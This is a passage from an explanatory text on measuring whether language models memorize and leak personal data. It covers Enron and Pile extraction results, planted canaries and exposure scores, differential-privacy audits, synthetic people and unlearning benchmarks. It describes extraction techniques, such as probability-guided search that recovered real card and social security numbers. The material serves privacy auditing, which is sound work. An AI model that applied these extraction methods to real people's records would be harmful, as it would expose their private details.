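An average leak rate can also fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose a model gives out Odile's home number whenever someone asks and never gives out anyone else's. The leak rate is 1% on a list of 100 people and 0.01% on a list of 10,000, but Odile is equally exposed in both cases. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) described an extreme case, a mock defence that always reveals whether one chosen record was in the training data and protects all the others. It passes the usual tests if the dataset is large enough. They also found a milder version of the problem in an ordinary image classifier.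 At the same low rate of false alarms, their membership inference method detected the most vulnerable training image 99.9% of the time, but only 4% of training images overall.

Unusual records may be especially likely to leak. In the study that counted Enron's area codes, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 on the emails, then repeated the training after replacing the area code in 1% of the emails with the rare 484. They scored leakage by comparing how well membership inference worked on the fine-tuned model and on a model trained without those emails. For GPT-2, one version of this score rose from 0.190 with the original area codes to 0.283 with the rare one. It was 0.340 for real emails with rare area codes. When they then tested six unlearning methods, the rare records leaked at least 20% more in most comparisons, although they leaked less in some of the Llama 2 results.

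Those scores measure whether someone can tell that an email was in the training data, so they don't show that the model would recite a rare number more readily. They do suggest that a person can be at risk because their record is unlike the others, and not only because the same string occurs hundreds of times. A few people will be at risk for both reasons. A random sample of targets may include hardly any of these people, so the tester should add some deliberately and report their results separately, in groups large enough that readers can't identify anyone. If the model's token probabilities are available, the report should also give the highest probability for any one person, which is still only the worst case among the people tested.

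### A comparison with ordinary web text

The Pile contains many genuine personal details outside the Enron emails, so Makhlouf and colleagues go too far in saying that no other public collection combines many such details with a confirmed place in a model's training data. In their 2026 study, Subramani and colleagues estimated that the Pile contains 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses, 4.4 million of IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) and about 307,000 of North American phone numbers.

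They drew a sample from all parts of the Pile, checked it by hand and kept 483 genuine details. They then gave Pythia models up to 80 of the tokens before each one and used greedy decoding. Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The larger model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses and 14.2% of the IP addresses, but only 3.3% of the phone numbers without a country code and 4.9% of those with one. It reproduced just six phone numbers in total.

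The 13.6% figure depends on the mix of details in the sample, where phone numbers made up a far larger share than they do in the Pile. Weighting the rates for the four types of detail by how common each type is in the Pile gives about 18%. Any single figure for all "personal details" depends on the mix in this way, so an audit should report a figure for each type.

These rates are well above the closest Enron result. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest GPT-Neo recovered 7.6% of the email addresses on Huang and colleagues' list. Pythia-2.8B, which is about the same size and also trained on the Pile, reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses in Subramani and colleagues' web sample. Much of the gap may come from how the two teams chose their targets, so it is not evidence that addresses from the web are easier to memorize. Huang and colleagues tested each pair of a name and an address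 once, whereas Subramani and colleagues sampled occurrences. An address that appears on a thousand pages was therefore a thousand times as likely to enter the web sample as one that appears once, and models reproduce repeated addresses best. Huang and colleagues also removed the easily guessed enron.com addresses, while the web sample kept addresses with obvious patterns.

### What harm a test on public data measures

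Every Enron address that a model reproduces was already on the web. But Huang and colleagues acknowledged in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* that a model can use public information in ways its owners did not intend, because people share some details without expecting them to spread.

How much access the model adds depends on the prompt. A prefix prompt copied from a public file adds none, because the address comes next in the file. A name prompt can add some, because the person asking doesn't have to know the file exists. Still, the Enron count mainly shows that the model can store and reveal a detail. If a model did the same with a hospital's letters, each leak might be the first time anyone outside the hospital had seen the information. Forty leaks in each case would be the same result about the model, but the harm would be very different.

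Even an address can be sensitive. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues point out that people with stalkers and victims of domestic abuse need to be able to remove anything that would help someone contact them. A tester can't tell from a list of addresses which ones belong to these people.

### What a tester can claim

Suppose a tester finds that a model trained on the Pile reproduces 30 of 400 Enron addresses, or 7.5%, after she removes copied and guessed ones. The table shows what she could report.

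| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The model reproduced 30 of these addresses | Yes, for the version she tested and the prompts and settings she used |
| The model can memorize email addresses from its training data | Yes, because she ruled out copying and guessing |
| It leaks more than another model that reproduced 10 | Yes for the Enron emails, if both models trained on them and repeated runs agree, but the order may differ on other data |
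| A new filter works, because it cut the 30 to 5 | Yes for these addresses, but not for other kinds of detail |
| The model would leak 7.5% of a hospital's email addresses | No, because repetition, training and prompts would all differ |
| The model would keep patients' diagnoses private | No, because the test did not look for any |
| Nobody's risk is above 7.5% | No, because 7.5% is an average |
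| A different model that reproduces none is safe to train on private letters | No, because it may never have seen the emails, or its developer may have masked the addresses |

To find out whether its own letters would leak, the hospital would need to test a model trained on them, or on text that resembles them in the ways that affect leakage.

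## Planting canaries

A hospital that trains its own model can produce this evidence without looking for any patient's details. Before training, it adds invented records to its letters, each with a secret that exists nowhere else. Afterwards, it measures how well the model memorized those secrets. The planted strings are called canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Because the hospital made up the secrets, the model can't have seen them in earlier training or worked them out from somebody's name. The hospital also knows exactly how many copies it planted, and nobody is harmed if the model reveals one.

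### The method step by step

Suppose the hospital is about to fine-tune a model to draft letters and wants to know whether it will memorize reference numbers. It can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a format, which is a sentence with a gap, such as "The reference number for Odile Farnborough is ______". Each canary gets a different invented name.
2. Fill each gap with six digits from a random number generator. Numbers that a person makes up tend to follow habits, which a model might guess.
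3. Make 400 canaries and pick 200 of them at random to plant. Keep the other 200 out of the training data as a matched set.
4. Insert the 200 a known number of times, for instance 50 of them once, 50 four times, 50 sixteen times and 50 sixty-four times.
5. Train the model with the settings planned for the final version, because the number of passes through the data and many other choices affect memorization.
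6. Calculate how probable the model finds each correct number compared with other numbers in the same sentence, for both the planted canaries and the matched set.

If the planted canaries score clearly higher than the matched set, the model memorized some of them. The matched set measures guessing, as decoys do in a test on real data, but this comparison is fairer because the two groups differ only by random selection.

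The hospital could plant the canaries in a trial model and then delete it. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* recommends planting them in the final model instead, which saves a training run and ensures the audit covers the model people will use.

### Exposure

To score a canary, the tester lists every string that could have filled the gap, from the most probable to the least, and finds the canary's place on the list, called its rank. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned the rank into a score called exposure, measured in bits:

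exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

There are a million six-digit numbers, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. Therefore

rank 1: 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 bits

rank 1,000: 19.9 − 10.0 ≈ 10 bits

rank 500,000: 19.9 − 18.9 = 1 bit

Each extra bit halves the rank. At 10 bits, someone who tried the numbers in the model's order would reach the right one on the thousandth guess, compared with an average of about 500,000 guesses without the model. This is dangerous if a login page or telephone service lets them check their guesses.

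A number that the model never trained on is equally likely to land anywhere on the list, so it has a 1 in 2ˣ chance of scoring at least *x* bits. That is 1 in 32 for 5 bits and about 1 in 1,000 for 10. This matters when a study reports only its highest-scoring canary. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) describes a test with ten canaries, each made up of "My ID is:" and six random digits. The canaries were planted 20 times, and the score was the highest exposure of the ten. Even if a model had trained on none of them, the best of ten would typically score nearly 4 bits by chance.

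A computer can rank a canary against a million numbers, but not against every possible 16-digit card number. Testers can instead rank it within a random sample, although the score can't exceed 14.3 bits with a sample of 20,000. Carlini and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to the sampled probabilities to estimate how many strings would rank above the canary. The resulting score can exceed the theoretical maximum.

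The top score means that the model assigns the planted number a higher probability than any other number in the same sentence, but the model may still not output it. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a nine-digit canary ranked first out of a billion possibilities. It began with a 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. The ranking also leaves out every continuation that isn't a number, such as "on the enclosed form". If the top-ranked reference number has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a user who samples at random needs about 6,900 tries for a 50% chance of seeing it.

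Someone who can read the model's token probabilities needs far fewer queries. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that always extends the most probable unfinished string first. It found a nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries, where trying every number would have taken a billion. In their tests with about a billion possible strings, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. These estimates can exceed the true maximum, which is 30 bits for that many strings. A tester should report both the exposure and how often the model outputs the canaries, because exposure reflects the risk from attackers who can read token probabilities, while the output rate reflects the risk from those who see only the model's text.

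### Planted and real secrets in one study

Carlini and colleagues published their study when language models were tiny by today's standards. The model in their first example had about 600,000 parameters and predicted one character at a time. They trained it on a collection of financial news to which they had added a single sentence containing a social security number. When they typed the start of that sentence and the first few digits of the number, the model supplied the remaining digits.

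*The Secret Sharer* ruled out overtraining, which many researchers would have blamed for memorization. An overtrained model has trained for so long that it gets worse on text it hasn't seen, but exposure rose while the model was still improving and peaked when the improvement stopped. Three standard remedies for overtraining, including storing each parameter in 8 bits, left the canary extractable. Repeating a canary strongly increased memorization. In a model that translated English into Vietnamese, a canary that appeared once in the training data stood out from nearly all the alternatives, and the model completely memorized one that appeared four times. Two models with nearly the same accuracy could differ greatly in how much they memorized, so a developer could use canaries to choose the safer way to train.

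Google planted canaries in the training data for Smart Compose, a feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. The model trained on the personal emails of millions of users, so a suggestion based on one person's message could appear on a stranger's screen. The researchers used phrases of five or seven random words and assumed an attacker knew the first two and last two words but not the one or three in the middle. They inserted the phrases between 1 and 10,000 times among more than a billion word sequences. The model showed no measurable memorization of the rarest phrases. Even for phrases inserted 10,000 times, exposure reached only about 10 bits, and the search program could not recover them. The team used the results to decide how often a unique phrase could appear in training and how much protective noise to add.

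To test whether models also memorize secrets that nobody planted, the researchers used the Enron emails, which already contained real ones. They removed the attachments and trained a separate model on the mail of each of the six employees who had sent a credit card number or social security number. The six had sent ten such secrets, and the search recovered three of them within hours: two card numbers and one social security number.

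The exposures of those three were 52, 48 and 32 bits. A card number with an exposure of 36 bits was not extracted, although the social security number was extracted at 32. There are ten million times as many possible card numbers, so a card number needs a much higher exposure to rank first. Exposures are therefore comparable only between secrets of the same form. The results show that the method detects memorization of secrets that nobody planted, but ten secrets and a few megabytes of text per model are too little to estimate how often a large model would leak such numbers.

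### Auditing differential privacy

Canaries can also check a mathematical promise. Developers usually train a model with differential privacy by capping how far each record can move the model's parameters and adding random noise. The strength of the protection is a number called epsilon (ε), and smaller is stronger. For any possible outcome, and whichever single record somebody adds or removes,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

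where δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001.

Imagine that a tester trains the model many times, tossing a coin before each run to decide whether to plant one particular canary. A colleague who doesn't know the result looks at each finished model and guesses whether the canary was in. Let the outcome be that he guesses "in". His true positive rate (TPR) is how often he guesses "in" when the canary was there, and his false positive rate (FPR) is how often he does so when it wasn't. The promise then becomes

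TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the guesser catches the canary 30% of the time with 1% false alarms, ε is at least ln(30), or about 3.4. If the developer had promised an ε of 2, nobody should be able to catch the canary more than about 7.4% of the time with 1% false alarms, so the software or the proof must contain a mistake. If the developer had promised 8, the result would be consistent with the promise, but an audit of this kind can't prove a privacy guarantee, because another guesser might do better.

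The bound of 3.4 was calculated as if both rates were exact. Because they are estimated from a limited number of runs, the tester should use the unfavourable end of the 95% interval for each rate. This lowers the bound to about 2.7 for 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without, and to about 1.4 for 100 of each.

Hardly anyone can afford to train a language model 200 times. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues proposed an audit that needs only one training run, and *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models. The tester makes 1,000 canaries, plants a random half in the training data, and then guesses which ones were planted. The simple formula no longer applies because the canaries share a run, but the number of correct guesses still gives a bound on ε. Ignoring δ, at most about 73% of guesses should be right on average if ε is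 1, and about 98% if ε is 4.

Panda and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an ε of 4. Across four set-ups, their strongest type of canary gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.97, compared with 0.09 for random strings. The audit used 100 guesses, and even 100 correct ones would have given a bound of only 2.99 at 99% confidence, so the result doesn't show that the model was four times as private as promised. The model also saw each canary about 100 times, which made the canaries easier to detect. When it saw each one about once, the bound was zero. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) improves such audits by choosing canaries that interfere less with each other, but finds that a single run still gives weaker results than many.

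Carlini and colleagues had also used canaries to test differential privacy. Their model's estimated exposure was 31 bits without differential privacy and never rose above 3.6 bits with it, even when they added so little noise that ε reached a billion or more and the privacy guarantee was meaningless. This suggests that even a little noise greatly reduces exposure, although they planted only one canary, and researchers have since developed stronger kinds.

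### Canaries that are easy to memorize

When developers test their own models with canaries, they usually use random ones. According to Panda and colleagues, Google tested its PaLM 2 and Gemini models with thousands of canaries made of random tokens and reported that the models memorized little. Over the same period, other researchers kept extracting real training text from large models. Panda and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the choice of data. People who extract text find whatever is easiest to extract, whereas a random string may be hard for a model to learn.

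"Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models" describes canaries designed to be easier to memorize. Each began with ordinary text and ended with one secret token. Some secrets were the rarest tokens in the training data. Others were pairs of tokens that almost never occur together, or entirely new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. The researchers fine-tuned ten models and measured what share of the planted canaries they could identify with a 1% false-alarm rate. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, they identified 4.2% with random secrets and 49.6% with new tokens.

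New tokens did worse than random ones on Llama 3.2 1B (28.2% against 44.2%), but the unusual pairs beat random tokens on all ten models. The 49.6% rate comes from fine-tuning in which only the secret counted towards the training score. When the model had to learn the whole text, as in ordinary pretraining, the rate for new tokens fell to 13.2%, against 0.8% for random ones.

A new token could never appear in a patient's letter. This doesn't matter when auditing differential privacy, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible record, but it is a serious problem when estimating the privacy risk to ordinary letters.

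### Models trained with and without planted text

Many laboratories can afford to repeat fine-tuning experiments, but few can afford to repeat training a model from scratch. For *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained models from scratch once and released everything. Their eight main models come in pairs, with one model trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with planted passages. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The team randomly chose whether each passage appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted text, so that the copy counts would be right. The planted text made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token collection and did not reduce the models' general ability.

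With these pairs, a tester can distinguish what a model outputs because of the planted text from what it would have output anyway. After 16 copies of a biography, the larger model trained on the smaller collection could almost always fill in a missing detail if the prompt gave the rest of the biography, but it succeeded much less often if given only the person's name. The researchers also planted chats under random usernames. After 64 copies, the same model could match a description of someone's personality to the right username out of ten 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, even though no chat had stated the link outright.

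*Hubble* also includes cases from the European Court of Human Rights among its planted text. These cases describe real people, not invented ones, so planting them raises the same consent questions as using the Enron emails.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) saves money differently, by running many experiments in one training run. One experiment compared three kinds of canary. The easiest to detect was a pattern of random noise added to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, followed by secret tokens. Because the noise isn't text, it resembles a real record even less than a new token does.

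### How the planting changes the score

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the same canary can look safe or fully memorized depending on how the tester plants it. The researchers, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added an invented name and a four-digit code to 64 of the questions and trained the model to include both in its answer. In one version of the training data, the question contained the code, and in the other, the word "redacted" replaced it. They always hid the code when they tested for memorization.

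Median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 copies when the code had been visible in training, but reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 copies when the code had been hidden. Training does little to make a model memorize a code it can copy from the question. The hospital's canaries should therefore match the model's real task. If the model tidies up drafts that already contain the reference number, the hospital should plant canaries with the number in both the draft and the finished letter. If the model has to produce the number from a patient's name, the canary's draft should omit the number.

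Timing also mattered. The table shows the median exposure, in bits, of canaries with eight copies each. The learning rate is the size of the adjustments the training software makes to the model, and many developers reduce it as training goes on.

| Where the copies appeared | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 | 8.2 |
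| Last fifth | 13.3 | 1.3 |

The model forgot some of the early canaries when the learning rate was constant, but when the rate fell during training, the late canaries hardly changed the model. Wei and colleagues found that their models memorized passages from the last quarter of training especially well, so they advise developers to put sensitive text early. In the OpenAI experiment, following that advice with a falling rate would have made the model memorize the sensitive text more.

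Other canaries in the same run can also change the result. Canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary had four copies, and 13.3 bits when others appeared more often. Wei and colleagues found hardly any such interference when they trained three more models, each with one type of planted text. Their planted passages were a tiny share of the data and differed from type to type, whereas the OpenAI canaries all had the same form. The model trained on them may have learned from the frequent ones to link names with codes in general, which would also help it with the rare ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend repeating an audit with secrets visible, hidden and replaced, and with different timing and mixtures of canaries, before applying its result to other records.

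### When the tester cannot train the model

Most outsiders can't plant canaries because they don't control the training data, but they can use random strings that are already in it. Rossi (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, pointed out that web text is full of such strings, including shortened web addresses and the keys programmers use to log in to servers. Anyone can generate more strings of the same kind to get a matched set for comparison, without retraining the model. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea. The tester still has to know that a particular string was in the training data, so the method suits models with published data better than closed ones. It also measures memorization of random strings, which look nothing like the text of a letter.

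An outsider can sometimes plant canaries in a closed system by signing up as an ordinary user. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), the auditor opens accounts with an AI service, uploads documents that contain a hidden marker, asks questions about them and rates the answers. If the company trains on its users' private documents and ratings, the marker should later change how the model behaves. This test can reveal whether the company trains on such data, but not what the model memorized before the test began.

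A company can give a model private records in its prompt without training the model on them. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests this setup by adding canaries to the prompt data, in the form of random characters, rare words or obviously false statements, and checking whether they influence the answers. For the hospital, this would test for leaks from retrieved records rather than memorized ones.

### Random strings and real records

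A model might memorize a random number more readily than an ordinary sentence because the number is unusual, or less readily because it has no pattern to learn. Carlini and colleagues advised testers to use canaries unlike the rest of the data to approach the worst case, and canaries similar to the data to estimate a typical case.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* compared several kinds of canaries. The Google researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with 3,000 planted canaries and held out another 3,000. Some canaries were random tokens, some were a fixed sentence with invented personal details, and some were real Enron emails that the researchers had set aside. Others were new emails written by a language model at a high temperature, which makes the wording odd but mostly keeps it recognizable as an email.

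These model-written emails were the easiest to detect and to reconstruct. Reconstructing a canary meant supplying its last 10 tokens from the 50 before them. The best temperature depended on the test: very odd text was easiest to detect, and moderately odd text was easiest to reconstruct. Random tokens did poorly unless the model saw them 30 times. The real emails leaked less than the model-written ones, so if a hospital's results followed the same pattern, testing with model-written letters would be more likely to overstate the risk to ordinary letters than to understate it. The main experiments used ten copies of each canary, which replaced 6.4% of the training emails. The researchers suggest fewer for a model that people will use.

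The best canary also depends on what the company releases. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a company keeps its model private and publishes only text the model has written. They found that canaries designed to stand out in tests of the model worked poorly in tests of that text.

### Reaching the worst case

A canary test can also miss the people at greatest risk. *OptiFluence* warns that hard-to-detect canaries may give a false sense of security. In the image classifier that Aerni and colleagues tested, the detection rate was 99.9% for the most vulnerable image but only 63% for the 500 most vulnerable images together, because vulnerability fell quickly after the first few.

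The researchers then made canaries that imitate the most vulnerable image, by giving 500 images random wrong labels, such as "truck" for a picture of a person. With these canaries, they came close to the worst case using 64 trained models, instead of the 20,000 they had needed to find it directly. The canaries also have to differ from one another. One picture of a boat on dry land is unusual, but a model that trains on hundreds of them learns that boats can be on land, and no single picture stands out. Similarly, if a hospital planted 200 letters about one invented disease, the model would learn about the disease, and no single letter would stand out.

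Letters have no exact equivalent of a wrong label, and Aerni and colleagues found that the right canaries depend on the defence. Some defences ignore labels, so mislabelled images can't test them. When they wrote, no one had a general way to find the strongest canaries for a given defence. Until someone does, the hospital can plant several kinds and base its decision on whichever leaks most.

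## Using synthetic records or licensed private data

A canary is usually one secret in one sentence, while a real patient appears in many documents, alongside a doctor, an employer and perhaps a sister. To test whether a model would memorize and connect such details, the hospital can invent whole people instead of single strings, or use real records with the permission of whoever controls them.

### Building an invented person

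The tester starts with a table in which each row describes one person. One row might describe Odile Farnborough, a 52-year-old valve engineer, and list her phone number, her penicillin allergy and her husband's name, Piers. A language model then writes documents from the row, such as a letter from her doctor, a complaint about a kettle and a forum post about knee pain. The tester searches the documents for each detail, because the language model may have left out or changed some. If Odile's phone number appears once in each of three documents and the tested model trains on the whole set five times, it processes the phone number 15 times.

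As with canaries, the tester trains the model on half of the invented people and holds back the rest for comparison. The table shows for certain who owns which phone number. The tester can also vary one thing at a time, for example by giving two groups the same details but putting one group in letters and the other in forum posts.

Selvam and Ghosh (2025) built *PANORAMA*, a large public set of this kind, with 384,789 texts about 9,674 invented people from eight English-speaking countries. To keep each person's details consistent, their software chose education based on age, a job based on education, and a salary based on the job and country. OpenAI's o3-mini then wrote an encyclopedia-style article about each person and used it to write social media posts, forum posts, reviews, comments and small ads. The online names vary from site to site, as real people's do, so a tester can check whether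 a model links accounts that belong to the same person. Generating everything cost $280.

To try out the data, Selvam and Ghosh trained four copies of Mistral 7B on part of it, repeating each text 1, 5, 10 or 25 times. They gave each copy the start of a text and counted a match if the copy's continuation was at least 80% similar to the original.

| Type of text | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 25 copies |
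|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ads | 4% | 36% | 44% | 68% |
| Comments | 8% | 44% | 56% | 56% |
| Reviews | 16% | 40% | 44% | 52% |
| Forum posts | 4% | 40% | 32% | 52% |
| Social media posts | 12% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| All | 8.8% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 51.2% |

The overall rise is clear, but the differences between types are less certain. Every figure for a single type is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the test used only 25 texts of each type. If so, the forum posts' drop from 40% to 32% would be a difference of two texts. The scores also measure the similarity of whole passages, so a continuation can be 80% similar and still get personal details such as a phone number wrong.

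*PANOPTICON* (2026), a later study of leaks from the text in a model's prompt, describes PANORAMA as an ethical way to study what models memorize, because it labels more than 30 kinds of personal detail without exposing anyone. The labels are not quite complete, however. Selvam and Ghosh report that o3-mini sometimes made up social media names missing from a person's profile, and that some of these names may remain after their corrections. A tester who checked only the profiles would conclude that the tested model had invented such a name, even if the model had memorized it.

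### Testing whether a model has forgotten someone

Invented people are also useful for testing unlearning, which ideally leaves a model behaving as if it had never trained on the chosen records. Testers can build a model for comparison by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model without those records. They usually can't do this with real people, because they would have to repeat the original training without those people's records.

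Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. To see whether the model still favoured the truth, they compared a reworded correct answer with five wrong ones:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the reworded correct answer

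Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and the wrong ones an average of 0.05, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.1, and the model has clearly learned something about the author. If it has no information about the author, the ratio should be nearer 1. Rewording the correct answer matters because a model can become less likely to repeat the exact sentence it trained on while still retaining the fact.

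Maini and colleagues calculated the ratio for every question about the removed authors, in both the unlearned model and the one that had never trained on them. They then used a statistical test to calculate the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A method failed if this probability was below 0.05. None of the four methods they tried passed when removing two authors. Some methods scored well when removing more authors, but the resulting models wrote gibberish even in answer to unrelated questions.

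Other researchers soon did better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 for removing two authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning methods. But the two-author test has only 40 questions. A method can pass if the number of questions with a truth ratio below a cut-off differs between the two models by no more than 12 at any cut-off. A score of 0.99 allows a difference of about four, which is a close match but doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten every fact about both people.

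TOFU also shows why a baseline is necessary even when the people are invented. Before Llama 2 was trained on any of the fictional authors, its answers already contained 36% of the wording of the correct ones, compared with 98% afterwards. The correct answers tend to repeat the question, so the model could get much of the wording right by copying the question, without any information about the authors.

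### Patterns in invented data

Language models asked to invent people tend to repeat the same details. In the first draft of TOFU, which had 50 invented authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980, many of them in 1975. Their book titles often included "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model could have guessed many of these details without training on them. Maini and colleagues fixed this by choosing the birthplace, birth year, parents' jobs and other details themselves and having GPT-4 write text based on them. Selvam and Ghosh chose the details with ordinary software and used a language model only to write the prose.

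Email addresses made from names are as easy to guess in synthetic records as in real data. A tester can apply the overlap measure from *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* before training a model, while the addresses are still easy to change.

Fake personal details that are safe to publish are often easy to guess. In North America, phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are set aside for fiction, so using them avoids giving a fictional person a real person's number. But each area code has only 100 of these numbers, so a model that has learned the format and knows the area code will guess the right one time in a hundred. It would almost never guess random digits correctly, but some of those numbers would belong to real people. A tester who plans to publish the records should use the reserved numbers and measure how often the model guesses correctly for fictional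 people whose records were left out of its training data. Random digits are fine if the records will stay on a private machine.

Combining common first names and surnames will also eventually produce a real person's full name, and the records may then attach an illness or a debt to it. The match can distort the test too, because the model may have been trained on facts about the real person. As a quick check, testers can ask the base model about each invented person before training and replace anyone about whom it gives specific and consistent answers.

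Synthetic datasets also usually lack records for the people their subjects know. PANORAMA's profiles include the names of parents and spouses, but Selvam and Ghosh generated each profile separately, so Piers has no profile or posts of his own. In a real mailbox, Odile's number might appear in a message from Piers to the school, and in three replies that quote it. To study leaks of that kind, a tester has to invent the families and offices first, then write the messages between their members.

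Finally, a synthetic dataset can end up in models' training data once it is published. TOFU has been on the web since January 2024, so any model trained since then may have been trained on its fictional profiles. For a recent model, it is safer to generate new profiles with the published method than to download the existing ones.

### Real people in synthetic data

Selvam and Ghosh found that articles written from profiles alone were repetitive, so they paired each profile with the Wikipedia biography of a real person. They told the model to follow the general course of that person's life, such as its setbacks and turning points, without using any of the facts. The model still copied some facts, and a filter that compared names and similar items removed 326 of the 10,000 articles. Such a filter can miss an unusual life story retold with new names, which someone who knew the person might still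 recognize.

Synthetic records sometimes include real personal data on purpose. In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can handle office tasks such as filing messages and arranging meetings. Their mailbox holds 65 invented messages on themes from the Enron emails, with none of the original text. But it keeps names associated with real people, along with their email addresses, roles and contact details. They state in the ethics section that synthetic content should not be equated with anonymized data, and that nobody should read the messages as statements by the people named.

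EmailBench doesn't test for leaks and would be a poor choice for that purpose. If a model fine-tuned on the 65 messages produced one of the addresses, the tester couldn't tell whether it came from those messages or from the original Enron emails. Replacing the names and addresses with invented ones would solve this problem and would also avoid attributing invented words to real people.

### Real and synthetic records in one study

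*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* allows a rough comparison of synthetic and private data. Marton Szep and colleagues, at a university hospital in Munich, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on about 30,000 synthetic financial documents and, separately, on two sets of their hospital's records. They gave the model the 50 tokens before each personal detail and counted how many of the details it produced.

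| Records | Details produced before fine-tuning | After | Different details before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic financial documents | 9,589 | 10,473 | 5,162 | 5,302 |
| Real pathology reports | 265 | 130 | 17 | 21 |
| Real discharge summaries | 2,148 | 1,378 | 1,138 | 1,091 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the rules for a match differed. For example, a detail in the pathology reports counted if it appeared anywhere in the collection, even if it was not the one that came next. Within the rows, fine-tuning seems to have increased leaks of synthetic details and reduced leaks of real ones.

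Most of this is guessing, however. The model had not been fine-tuned on the records when it produced the "before" figures, yet for the synthetic documents the "before" figure is 92% of the figure after fine-tuning. Those documents contained stock values such as "John Doe" and "janedoe@mail.com", which any model could supply. In the discharge summaries, nearly all of the fall came from postcodes, which dropped from 775 to 30, and the 775 were repetitions of just 19 postcodes. The fine-tuned model guessed fewer postcodes, but that doesn't mean it had memorized less about the patients.

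Names are better evidence. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of each name in the discharge summaries, the count of real names rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after it. But four repeat runs gave only 29 to 36, and in every run the model produced 12 to 15 different names, compared with 15 before fine-tuning. The increase was therefore small and uncertain.

Results for one defence, differential privacy, also differed between the two kinds of data. It slightly reduced the count for the synthetic documents, from 10,473 to 10,001, but for the pathology reports the count was 269 with it and 130 without. This is weak evidence that the defence did harm, because the number of different details in the pathology reports hardly changed (19 against 21), but it is still a good reason not to choose a defence on synthetic results alone.

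Repetition had a weaker effect in the hospital records than PANORAMA would suggest. A name's frequency in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it. Names in the letterheads were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the learning rate was ten times higher. Selvam and Ghosh repeated whole texts, whereas a name in a hospital's files recurs in different contexts, only some of which matter to the model's task. A synthetic set that copies each document 25 times may therefore exaggerate the effect of repetition in real files.

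Whether synthetic records are suitable depends on the test. *On the Privacy of LLMs* used synthetic conversations in one test for ethical reasons, but it used real Enron details in its extraction test, which examined models that had already been trained.

### How access agreements work

Some owners of private records let researchers use them under a contract. The closest equivalent to the Enron emails is the *Avocado Research Email Collection*, the mail of a defunct technology company. Oard, Webber and colleagues released it in February 2015 through the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers. According to NYU's *Text Data Mining*, the collection comes from the Outlook files of 282 accounts, three of which yielded nothing. Some accounts did not belong to a person.

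Applicants for the Avocado email collection sign an agreement as individuals or for an organization. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Avocado Collection End User Agreement* is for people doing linguistic research or technology development, and warns that the emails may contain sensitive personal details that need special protection. Non-members of the consortium can license the collection for a fee, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Only two weeks left to enjoy 2015 membership savings* (2015). A university that holds a copy may have its own procedure. For example, Stanford Linguistics' *Accessing corpora* lists Avocado among the collections that require a special signed agreement from each user. Before starting, a tester should ask the consortium in writing whether an extraction test is a permitted use.

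Sherwood Partners, the firm that owns the collection, gave the permission in the agreement. An owner can license a company's files, but that doesn't mean that the employees who wrote the emails, or the people who wrote to them, consented. The contract adds control, because the consortium knows who has a copy and what they promised. Contamination is also less likely than with Enron because the collection was never a free download, though someone may have posted parts of it.

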